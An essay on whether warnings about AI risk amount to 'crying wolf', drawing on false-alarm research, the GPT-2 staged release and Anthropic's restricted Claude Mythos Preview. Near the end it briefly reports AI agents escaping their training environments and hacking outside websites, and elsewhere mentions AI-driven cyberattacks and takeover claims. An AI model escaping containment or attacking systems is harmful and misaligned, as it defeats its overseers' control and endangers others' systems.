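# Crying wolf about AI risk: false alarms, credibility and public attention

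## What does "crying wolf" mean, and do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

To cry wolf is to raise an alarm about a danger that does not arrive. Critics often say that people who warn about harm from artificial intelligence do this, and that the public will have stopped listening by the time a warning is right. Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, writes on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that several people have asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over some earlier GPT model. She knew of nobody who had, but she suspects she was too quick to say so, as if a single unfulfilled warning would have been a disgrace.

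The phrase comes from Aesop's fable about a boy minding sheep who keeps shouting that there is a wolf. The farmers run to help and find nothing, so when a wolf does come they stay where they are, and it eats the flock. In the version that the psychologist Jared LeClerc (2014) quotes in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, the moral is that nobody believes liars even when they tell the truth. Modern usage, as Grace points out, has mostly dropped the lying. People who were honestly alarmed about something that turned out fine are now also said to have cried wolf, and they get much of the blame that the boy did.

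Researchers who study warnings use a more neutral term, "false alarm", for any warning after which the harm does not occur. This can happen for several reasons. The warner may have lied, like the boy. The warning may have been a reasonable one about something unlikely, in which case the absence of harm proves little. People may have acted on the warning and prevented the harm. Or the press may have made a mild warning stronger, as arguably happened in 2019 when OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2. Ordinary people make some of these distinctions unprompted. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 Americans in counties with a recent tornado or tornado warning what a false alarm was. About 41% described a warning that had good grounds but did not come true. Another 35% described one that forecasters or spotters had no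 good reason to give, and some of these people thought the forecasters were lying.

Prevented harm is the hardest kind to judge afterwards, and the Year 2000 computer bug is the standard example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared that computers would mistake 2000 for 1900 and fail. According to Slate's *Was Y2K a Waste?*, the United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and estimates for the world run from $300 billion to $500 billion. Very little then went wrong. In *Y2K Aftermath*, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem called it a crisis averted, but admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising". It suggested that outsiders had poor information about other countries, and had underestimated both the repairs made in the last two months of 1999 and the influence of multinational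 companies on their host countries. The committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, said there had been more failures abroad than the press reported, because embarrassed people kept quiet about them (Deseret News, *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*). The economist John Quiggin, who had predicted few critical problems anywhere, complains in *Y2K* that almost no serious peer-reviewed research weighed the threat or the costs and benefits of the responses to it. Quiggin says most people simply remember "another panic and false alarm".

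### How many false alarms are worth it

Whether it was reasonable to warn of an unlikely harm depends on what the precaution costs. Say that it costs *C*, that it prevents a loss *L*, and that the harm has probability *p*. Taking the precaution costs *C* whatever happens. Going without costs *L* with probability *p*, which is *pL* on average. So the precaution pays when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

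*p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio on the right is the warning threshold. In Grace's shepherd example, if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than turning out for nothing, it is worth tolerating up to 99 false alarms to stop one real attack. With 99 false alarms and one real one, the farmers turn out a hundred times, which is as bad as losing the flock, so they break even.

This makes it hard to tell a good lookout from a bad one. A shepherd who shouts whenever there is a 1% chance of a wolf, and always estimates that chance correctly, still has a 37% chance of raising a hundred alarms without a wolf appearing (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). Judging the shepherd only by whether a wolf came would be outcome bias. But Grace also recognizes that nobody wants to excuse an unlimited number of alarms on these grounds, so she proposes collecting long records of people's predictions and scoring them numerically.

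The farmers have their own *C* and *L*, which differ from the shepherd's because the flock isn't theirs. If *C*, what they lose by dropping their work, is a tenth of *L*, what they would lose to the wolf, they gain by coming only if at least one alarm in ten is real. A shepherd who shouts at a 2% risk is acting sensibly given his own *C* and *L*, but he is teaching the farmers to stay at home. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) models this as a game between an authority that can order an evacuation and a person who can obey or stay put. Only the authority sees the signal from a detector, so the person has to work out how likely an order is to mean a real threat. If the authority orders people out on weak signals as well as strong ones, that likelihood can fall below the point at which leaving is worth the trouble. A fully rational person then ignores every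 order, including those based on strong signals.

A false alarm may do more harm than wasting a precaution. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, simulated a flood-warning system over a thousand years and called this added harm an "implicit cost": false alarms lower trust, people prepare less, and the next real flood does more damage. If each false alarm carries an implicit cost *K*, the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*)/(*L* + *K*). With Grace's numbers and a *K* ten times the cost of turning out, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, and the tolerable number of false alarms per wolf drops from 99 to 9. If *K* is close to zero, the threshold stays near 1%. Measuring *K* requires observing what people do.

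### What people do after false alarms

The cry-wolf effect is a fall in trust in warnings, or in response to them, caused by earlier false alarms. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory by threatening people with painful shocks and then cancelling them. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, each cancellation made the alarm less credible.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested more cleanly whether people also stop acting on warnings. Its 354 students each managed a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most students had advice from a computer aid, which the researchers had set to recommend salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing.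 The roads froze on 18 of the nights. LeClerc reports the full results using a compliance score, where 1.00 means that students with the advice chose no differently from students without it.

| Aid recommends salting at | Recommendations | False alarms | Freezes missed | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance | Money left if obeyed every night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $14,000 |
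| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $15,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $10,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $0 |

Even the best aid, which had a 20% threshold, raised a false alarm almost two times in three. Students whose aid had a lower threshold, and so gave more false alarms, trusted it less, followed it less and made worse decisions. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that the researchers described this cry-wolf effect as moderate. Among students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no detectable difference to trust, compliance or decisions. At 40%, students still trusted the aid but stopped following it, perhaps because it missed so many freezes, and anyone who had always followed it would have ended with nothing. No group had an aid that was usually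 right, so the experiment compares many false alarms with slightly more.

Telling people the probability of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. When the aid set at 20% also showed this probability, compliance rose from 1.11 to 1.20 and decisions improved. This partly answers the farmers' objection, since people who know the probability can apply their own thresholds. But even an accurate low probability can reassure people who should still take the precaution, which matters for anyone warning of unlikely disasters. In an earlier version of the task, when the chance of freezing was around 17% to 23% and salting was only just worthwhile, students who saw the probability salted less than students who saw a plain temperature forecast.

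The evidence from outside the laboratory comes from American tornado warnings. About three in four are false alarms, and the share varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used that variation to explain casualties between 1986 and 2004. Where the false-alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were between 12% and 29% higher and expected injuries between 14% and 32% higher, other things being equal. If that is right, *K* is large. But casualty figures do not show who took shelter, and counties with many false alarms may differ from the rest in ways that a regression misses.

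Trainor and colleagues measured behaviour more directly by telephoning people within about a month of 17 weather events. For each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action fell by about 2%. Yet most residents greatly underestimated the ratio. Nearly 65% rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though more than half the warnings were false in most areas. People's own impression of the frequency did not predict what they did, so it is not obvious how false alarms would produce the effect in the data. The researchers urge caution. Their response rate was only 11%, and they note that most earlier work on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect.

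In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) also found no such effect. They surveyed about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States, who guessed on average that 39% of their local tornado warnings were false. The true figure in their counties was about 87%. Neither a county's actual false alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether people had taken protective action, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. People mostly reported feeling relief and gratitude after a false alarm. About 58% said one would make them more likely to listen next time, although 44% said it would make them more critical. These answers are self-reported, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false, which left less variation in false alarm rates to compare.

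The two tornado studies that found an effect looked at deaths or recent memories, which is a reason to favor their findings. The evidence best fits a *K* somewhat above zero, but none of it shows a few false alarms ending the response altogether, as they do in the fable.

### Tired of warnings that are true

People can also stop listening when no alarm has been false. Warning fatigue is weariness from hearing similar warnings many times. Most research on it concerns health campaigns, where it is called message fatigue. *Meta-Analytic Evidence That Message Fatigue is Associated With Unintended Persuasive Outcomes* (2024) pools 18 studies with 24,236 participants. Wearier people were less inclined to follow the messages' advice, but the correlation was modest (−0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variation between people. It also differed a lot between studies, for reasons the analysis could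 not explain. A systematic review, *No More Messages*, lists the volume and frequency of messages among the strong causes of fatigue.

Most of these studies, however, questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether the messages wore people out or whether people who were already fed up noticed the messages more. Li and Shen (2026), in *On the Impact of Chronic Message Fatigue on Informational and Behavioral Outcomes*, surveyed American adults twice about COVID-19 and influenza vaccine messages, reaching 601 people the first time and 305 the second. In each round, more fatigued people had weaker intentions to act, as other studies have found. But people who had seen more messages in the first round were less fatigued in the second. This does not show that repetition is harmless, because half the sample had dropped out by then and the most fatigued people may well have been the most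 likely to leave. It does cast doubt on the idea that every further message adds to fatigue.

How much of this applies to AI is uncertain, because weather warnings are frequent, local and soon checked. The counties in the survey by Lim and colleagues had each received about 12 or 13 tornado warnings in five years. Every warning covered a definite area and period, so once it expired it was clear whether there had been a tornado. A warning that AI may cause a catastrophe often has no date or place. The audience can dismiss it as a false alarm while the person who gave it thinks the danger is still ahead, and AI has no equivalent of a weather office to settle the disagreement.

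False alarms may do more harm when disasters are rare. In a simulation by Sawada and colleagues, trust mattered more where floods were infrequent, because forecasters had few chances to regain it by being right. The model assumes that false alarms reduce trust, so this result is only a reason for concern. Lim told Nautilus that how people respond to tornado alarms in a region used to them may be a poor guide to how they would respond to something unprecedented, such as a dam breach. In July 2020, sirens in Carnation, Washington, announced by mistake that the dam upstream had failed, and residents fled or sat in traffic expecting to drown. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that nobody else was coming, but the director of the town's senior centre says the episode left the centre better prepared.

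## Was OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 a false alarm?

On February 14, 2019, the research lab OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release the full version. Grace's acquaintances probably had this episode in mind when they asked whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf over an earlier GPT model.

GPT-2 continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI trained it on text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported that the model's writing could stay coherent for a page or more, though a good sample usually took a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. The model also sometimes made factual errors,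 such as describing fires burning under water.

OpenAI withheld the trained model, the training code and the dataset, citing concerns about malicious use. It listed these possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing. It did publish a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model.

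At that point OpenAI set no date for releasing the rest and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, publishing larger versions step by step while watching for misuse. It also began sharing the largest versions privately with selected partners.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
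| February | 124 million | 8% | not given |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The scores come from a Cornell University survey that asked people how credible they found text from each version. Older accounts give the first two sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters because OpenAI had miscounted, as it explains in the notes to its published code.

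### Who called it "too dangerous"

OpenAI was cautious in describing its decision to withhold the full model, calling it an experiment and writing that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped to limit how many did so at first to give researchers more time to discuss the consequences. The phrase "too dangerous" does not appear in the announcement or in the posts that accompanied the August and November releases.

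The phrase "too dangerous" came from headline writers. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the Independent's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the judgment to OpenAI. Wired ran "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", which Ruder, in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, cited as an example of fear-mongering. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a similar headline "overwrought". Later articles repeated the attribution. In November, Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) still said that GPT-2's creators had initially deemed it too dangerous, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) puts the phrase in quotation marks as OpenAI's own.

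OpenAI's representatives tried to correct this. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reports that they said they had not meant to suggest to journalists that they knew GPT-2 was dangerous. They just weren't sure it was safe, and they were more worried about text generators in general. But OpenAI had helped create the misunderstanding. Its advance email to selected journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing such models, so it is not surprising that reporters conflated the two.

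### Critics and defenders

Some researchers thought OpenAI was after publicity. In tweets that Packt Hub collected, Anima Anandkumar accused it of hyping its work, spreading fear and obstructing replication, and Mark Riedl called the affair a "win-win-win for OpenAI". OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, which gave these critics some support. Another researcher, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen the large model but no researcher he knew of had. Lowe, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, admitted that outsiders could not rule out a publicity motive. OpenAI was courting coverage and, as a non-profit, probably gained donations from it. Lowe had been an intern there and believed the staff were sincere, partly from knowing many of them. Even if OpenAI wanted publicity, its warning could still have been correct.

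Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, blamed the press as well. In a blog post that Zeus News reproduces, he called GPT-2's results "interesting but not surprising" and asked why they were news at all. He argued that stories about AI have a guaranteed audience, so hurried journalists will write one about almost any post on a famous lab's blog. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, put more of the blame on OpenAI, which had published a bulleted list of risks without anything close to a rigorous assessment. By withholding the model, OpenAI had also stopped independent researchers from doing that assessment.

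EFF also worried about the effect on open research. Google had fully released its language model BERT less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. If a respected lab stopped publishing, companies with commercial reasons for secrecy might feel free to do the same. Hugh Zhang also argued for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang wrote that secrecy may be the only defense against a destructive technology, but that a technology that deceives people loses most of its power once everyone knows about it, as happened with Photoshop. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 wrote well enough to be much use to a propagandist. In OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals have one horn in the first sentence and four in the next. Zhang would still have accepted a short delay with a fixed release date, which is close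 to what OpenAI ended up doing.

The objection most relevant to the decision is that other people could easily build the same model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that making a copy within a month would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, and perhaps twice that after trial and error. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy the hardware for about $20,000. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

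This changes the arithmetic of the warning threshold. In the shepherd example, turning out prevents the whole loss *L*. If withholding a model prevents only a fraction *s* of the loss, because someone else soon supplies a copy, it is worth its cost *C* only when

*p* > *C*/(*sL*).

If a safeguard that prevents all of the harm is worth taking at a 1% risk, one that prevents only a tenth of the harm is worth taking only if the risk is at least 10%. So a person could agree that text generators were dangerous and still think it pointless to withhold GPT-2, which was roughly Lipton's position.

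Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organization fast.ai, still saw some value in a delay. In computer security, people who find a flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details, and a couple of months would give everyone a chance to do that here. But those most likely to run a serious disinformation campaign, such as foreign governments, could afford $100,000, while many people who might build defenses could not. Howard admitted not knowing whether OpenAI should release the model.

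Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI outright in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Zelikman worried most that people would use the model to fake public support for a cause with huge numbers of short, varied comments. Readers are unlikely to check a two-line comment for consistency, so Zhang's point about the unicorns matters less here than for a long article. Zelikman expected a copy to be online within months whatever OpenAI did, and valued the decision largely as practice, on a case with limited stakes, for harder ones later.

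### What OpenAI found

By the time OpenAI published its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, its partners had tested some of these fears. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged articles by GPT-2 credible, against 83% for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result applies to GPT-2 working with a human editor. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that the model could produce propaganda for four ideologies after further training on chosen texts.

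When OpenAI released the full model, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had done so. It also counted in favor of release that the full model's text was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, which was already available.

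That lack of evidence means less if misuse would have been hard to spot. OpenAI's best detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and OpenAI thought a working system would probably need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. The difference matters most when machine-written posts are rare. Suppose that one post in a hundred is machine-written and that a detector is right about 95% of posts of either kind. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones, but also 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five flags in six are false alarms. At 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. A modest campaign using GPT-2 could therefore have gone unnoticed in 2019, though a large and damaging one would have been harder to miss. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

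### Was the warning wrong?

As a forecast about GPT-2 itself, the warning was a false alarm, since no serious harm of the kinds OpenAI listed came to light. Withholding the model is unlikely to have prevented such harm. The Decoder suggests that the harm didn't appear partly because alternatives to GPT-2 had become available, but those could have been misused in the same ways. If they did no great damage either, GPT-2 probably wouldn't have done much. Yochai Benkler of Harvard had offered a better explanation in July 2019, summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *Could 'fake text' be the next global political threat?* (2019). He argued that extremists and trolls write the most damaging fake news, about subjects that already stir up hatred, so making text easier to produce would change little.

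A false alarm can still have been reasonable, but the evidence that this one was is mixed. OpenAI put no probability on any of the four misuses, so nobody can score its forecast, and it openly doubted its decision. Calling the warning foolish only because nothing happened would be outcome bias. But EFF's complaint that the risk assessment was thin still stands, since EFF made it in February, before anyone knew the outcome.

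The warning looks better as a forecast about later models. OpenAI expected language models to keep improving with more data and computing power, which they did, and to become more dangerous as they improved. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated AI cyberattacks as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition describes real ones, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors. This supports OpenAI's general worry more than its specific concerns in 2019, which were mostly about fake text and did not include breaking into computers. OpenAI's forecast was also hard to get wrong because it gave no date or level of ability at which the harm would start.

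OpenAI also described the GPT-2 release as a trial of how to publish risky research. Its *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) presents staged release as a way to make time to analyze risks and benefits between versions. Other developers followed this example for a while. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, lists several, including AI21 Labs, which released only a medium-sized version of its text generator. Connor Leahy, who had independently replicated the full GPT-2, withheld his version to help establish the norm. Crootof is a sympathetic source, having commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement.

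MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported more divided opinions. Vanya Cohen, who had made an open-source copy of GPT-2, argued that withholding the original slowed work on detecting fake text more than it slowed copying. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, whose institute had adopted staged release for its own model, approved of the process but questioned "all the fanfare".

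By November other groups had released larger models than GPT-2, so holding back the full model until the last stage of the release protected nobody. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan in order to provide a complete test case of staged release. The precedent did not last long. According to The Decoder, the industry settled on testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

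On April 7, 2026, Anthropic held back its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what people might do with it, as OpenAI had with GPT-2. Anthropic said the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and limited it to organizations that would use it for defense. Three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement.

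When Anthropic warned about its Mythos model, RubicOnline (2026) reminded readers that OpenAI had said much the same about GPT-2 seven years before, and quoted the Guardian's headline of the time, "Brace for the robot apocalypse". Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a skeptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. The developer Simon Willison said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected that the caution was justified this time.

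Anthropic presented more evidence of risk than OpenAI had. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, some decades old, including flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, along with up to $100 million in credits to use the model to secure their software.

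In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding a flaw from exploiting a known one. For exploitation, it combined about fifteen tests into one scale and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI replied that some of those comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

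The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organizations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than those tools. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities were not just hype, and that its main advantages in searching were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws mattered.

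Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as "a step up" from earlier models, with the clearest improvement in simulated attacks that take many steps. But the institute could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn noted.

On June 9, about two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5, and a version for the general public, Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the public version either refuses requests in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity or passes them to a less capable model. OpenAI had taken nine months to release GPT-2, and that release had no such protection because anyone could download the model and run it as they liked.

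The most important difference between the two cases is the kind of evidence. OpenAI published samples showing that GPT-2 could write, but they could not show whether it would harm anyone, because that depended on how propagandists and readers would behave. Anthropic pointed to flaws in particular programs, which the programs' owners could confirm and repair. Because companies could make those repairs, an objection that EFF raised against OpenAI in 2019 does not apply to Mythos Preview. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until someone has fixed it, and EFF replied that no company could issue a repair for a public that believes fake news.

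More outsiders could also check the claims about Mythos Preview than could check those about GPT-2. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, the only outsiders known to have tried the full model were a few journalists, and research partners had to wait until May. Companies with their own security teams had access to Mythos Preview from the start, and the British institute could compare it with other models. But Anthropic chose its partners and paid for much of their use, and most independent researchers were shut out in April 2026, as they had been in February 2019.

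If no wave of attacks follows, people will probably say that Anthropic cried wolf as well. As with the Year 2000 bug, that will be hard to judge, because organizations have been repairing the flaws in the meantime. There will at least be a public list of the repairs, but it won't show how many of those flaws an attacker would have found, or how many an older model could have found for the same money.

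## Do early or frequent warnings cost the people who give them their credibility?

People were making this complaint about AI warnings in general long before Mythos. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, with the public starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". The complaint can hold even if no single warning was foolish, because each new model released without a catastrophe looks like another false alarm. After enough of these, people might reasonably stop listening, especially if they learn that those giving the warnings make money from them.

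### Which predictions failed?

The charge of crying wolf would be easy to prove if AI safety advocates had made specific predictions that failed. One advocate, who had often heard the accusation but never seen an example, asked on Twitter for predictions of AI catastrophe that had turned out false. No reply met the advocate's admittedly high standard. This was a weak test because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them already agreed with the advocate.

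Some well-known warnings are not failed predictions. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast false before 2043.

The search did find regulatory thresholds that were too low. In 2023 a policy group called The Future Society proposed audits and strict security for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers who could not prove such a model "absolutely trustworthy" would have to stop work on it or withdraw it. But Meta had already trained Llama 2 70B with more than 10^23 operations and let anyone download it. Proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, since a precaution can be justified even when the disaster is unlikely.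 Still, critics can fairly say that the group wanted heavy restrictions on models that turned out to be harmless.

Critics of the AI industry often count other predictions as well as warnings when they judge its record. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and that working in the industry makes them less reliable. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, lists several failed predictions, but the only ones with deadlines are promises, such as Bill Gates' claim in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years. Those broken promises are a reason to distrust technology executives' forecasts in general, but they are little help in judging Hinton's.

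The advocate who searched Twitter also said the charge would become fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years, or by about January 2035. Other people have since offered earlier dates. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade" (Ball, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*). The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within six to 12 months AI models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). Both men wrote "could", so it will be hard to agree on whether they were wrong.

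As its title suggests, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the opposite complaint, that AI safety's warnings can't be proved false. It says that AI safety has no standard argument or central text for a critic to answer. A single warning can't be both untestable and failed, but both complaints can be true of a movement in which some people name dates and others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refuse to. A commenter on Grace's *How much should the ideal person cry wolf* points out that punishing failed predictions rewards people for leaving out dates. Another replies that listeners treat undated predictions as useless from the start, so the people who make them have no credibility to lose.

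### What ten quiet years are worth

The blogger Scott Alexander objects to treating past false alarms as evidence of safety. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, he imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient, now sure the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander thinks critics of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, reasoned like the patient when they argued that earlier worries about smaller models had not come true.

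The drug example works because every drug is poisonous at some dose. Alexander contrasts it with a person who predicts at every election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. Nothing makes that outcome more likely each time, so listeners should quickly lose trust in someone who gives it a high probability and turns out to be wrong. Whether AI is like the drug depends on the warning. Alexander says it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists. That is hard to dispute, and it is a good defense of warnings about misuse. But it doesn't establish that AI will ever try to take control or kill everyone, so using the drug comparison to defend warnings about those outcomes assumes much of what skeptics deny.

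How much trust a warner should lose also depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a warner puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% a year and a skeptic puts it at 0.5%, and a listener thinks them equally likely to be right. Then ten years pass without a catastrophe. If the warner was right, the chance of that was 0.95^10, or about 0.60. If the skeptic was right, it was 0.995^10, or about 0.95. The listener's confidence in the warner should therefore fall from 50% to

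0.60/(0.60 + 0.95) ≈ 39%.

The same calculation is much harsher on people who gave higher probabilities.

| Warner's stated risk per year | Chance of ten quiet years if the warner is right | Confidence in the warner afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 39% |
| 20% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Ten quiet years almost refute someone who said 50% a year. For someone who said 5% a year, it would take about 48 quiet years to bring the chance that they were right down to 10%. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. If we take that as exactly 10% and compare it with a skeptic's 1%, a listener who began undecided should still, after a quiet decade, give Hubinger's estimate a 48% chance of being the better one. Listeners may reasonably find this irritating, but a quiet decade is likely under both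 estimates, so it is weak evidence against the higher one.

These figures assume the risk is the same every year. A warner who expected most of the danger to come later, from stronger models, should lose less trust over the early years. But they have to say so beforehand. Otherwise they can keep postponing the predicted danger, and no number of quiet years will count against them.

Extinction warnings have an additional problem because nobody would be left to look back on a correct one. Anyone who checks the record will find that every such warning so far was either false or is still undecided, even if the danger was great and humanity was lucky. The lack of a confirmed extinction warning therefore cannot separate good warners from bad ones, but their predictions about smaller events might. Jones wrote in October 2026 that none of the industry's alarms, including those about loss of control,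 had come to pass. Yet according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), AI agents had recently got out of the closed environments where companies were training them and hacked into outside websites. That is far from a catastrophe, but people who warned that companies would struggle to contain their systems deserve some credit.

### Who gains from sounding dangerous

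Criti-hype is criticism or alarm that advertises a technology by exaggerating its power. Jones accuses AI executives of it and complains of no longer knowing whether a new "catastrophe" is real or a sign that a company is about to list on the stock market. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that alarm might appeal to investors because companies that have raised so much money need to be selling something extraordinarily powerful, and a technology that could wipe out civilization could presumably also do routine work such as answering email. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when their chief executives gave their warnings in September 2026.

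Alarm about the future may also suit companies by drawing regulators' attention away from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts AI executives with the tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril notes that a 2021 European Commission document on AI risks did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the AI companies' language about extinction, and a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This order of events fits the theory but doesn't show that the warnings caused the change.

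Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the theory on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In experiments with 10,800 people, participants who read about existential risk stayed alert to present harms, and they remained more worried about problems such as bias, misinformation and job losses than about existential risk. This is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract the public from those problems. Kayser-Bril's argument is mainly about politicians, though, who have limited time for legislation even if they can worry about several things at once.

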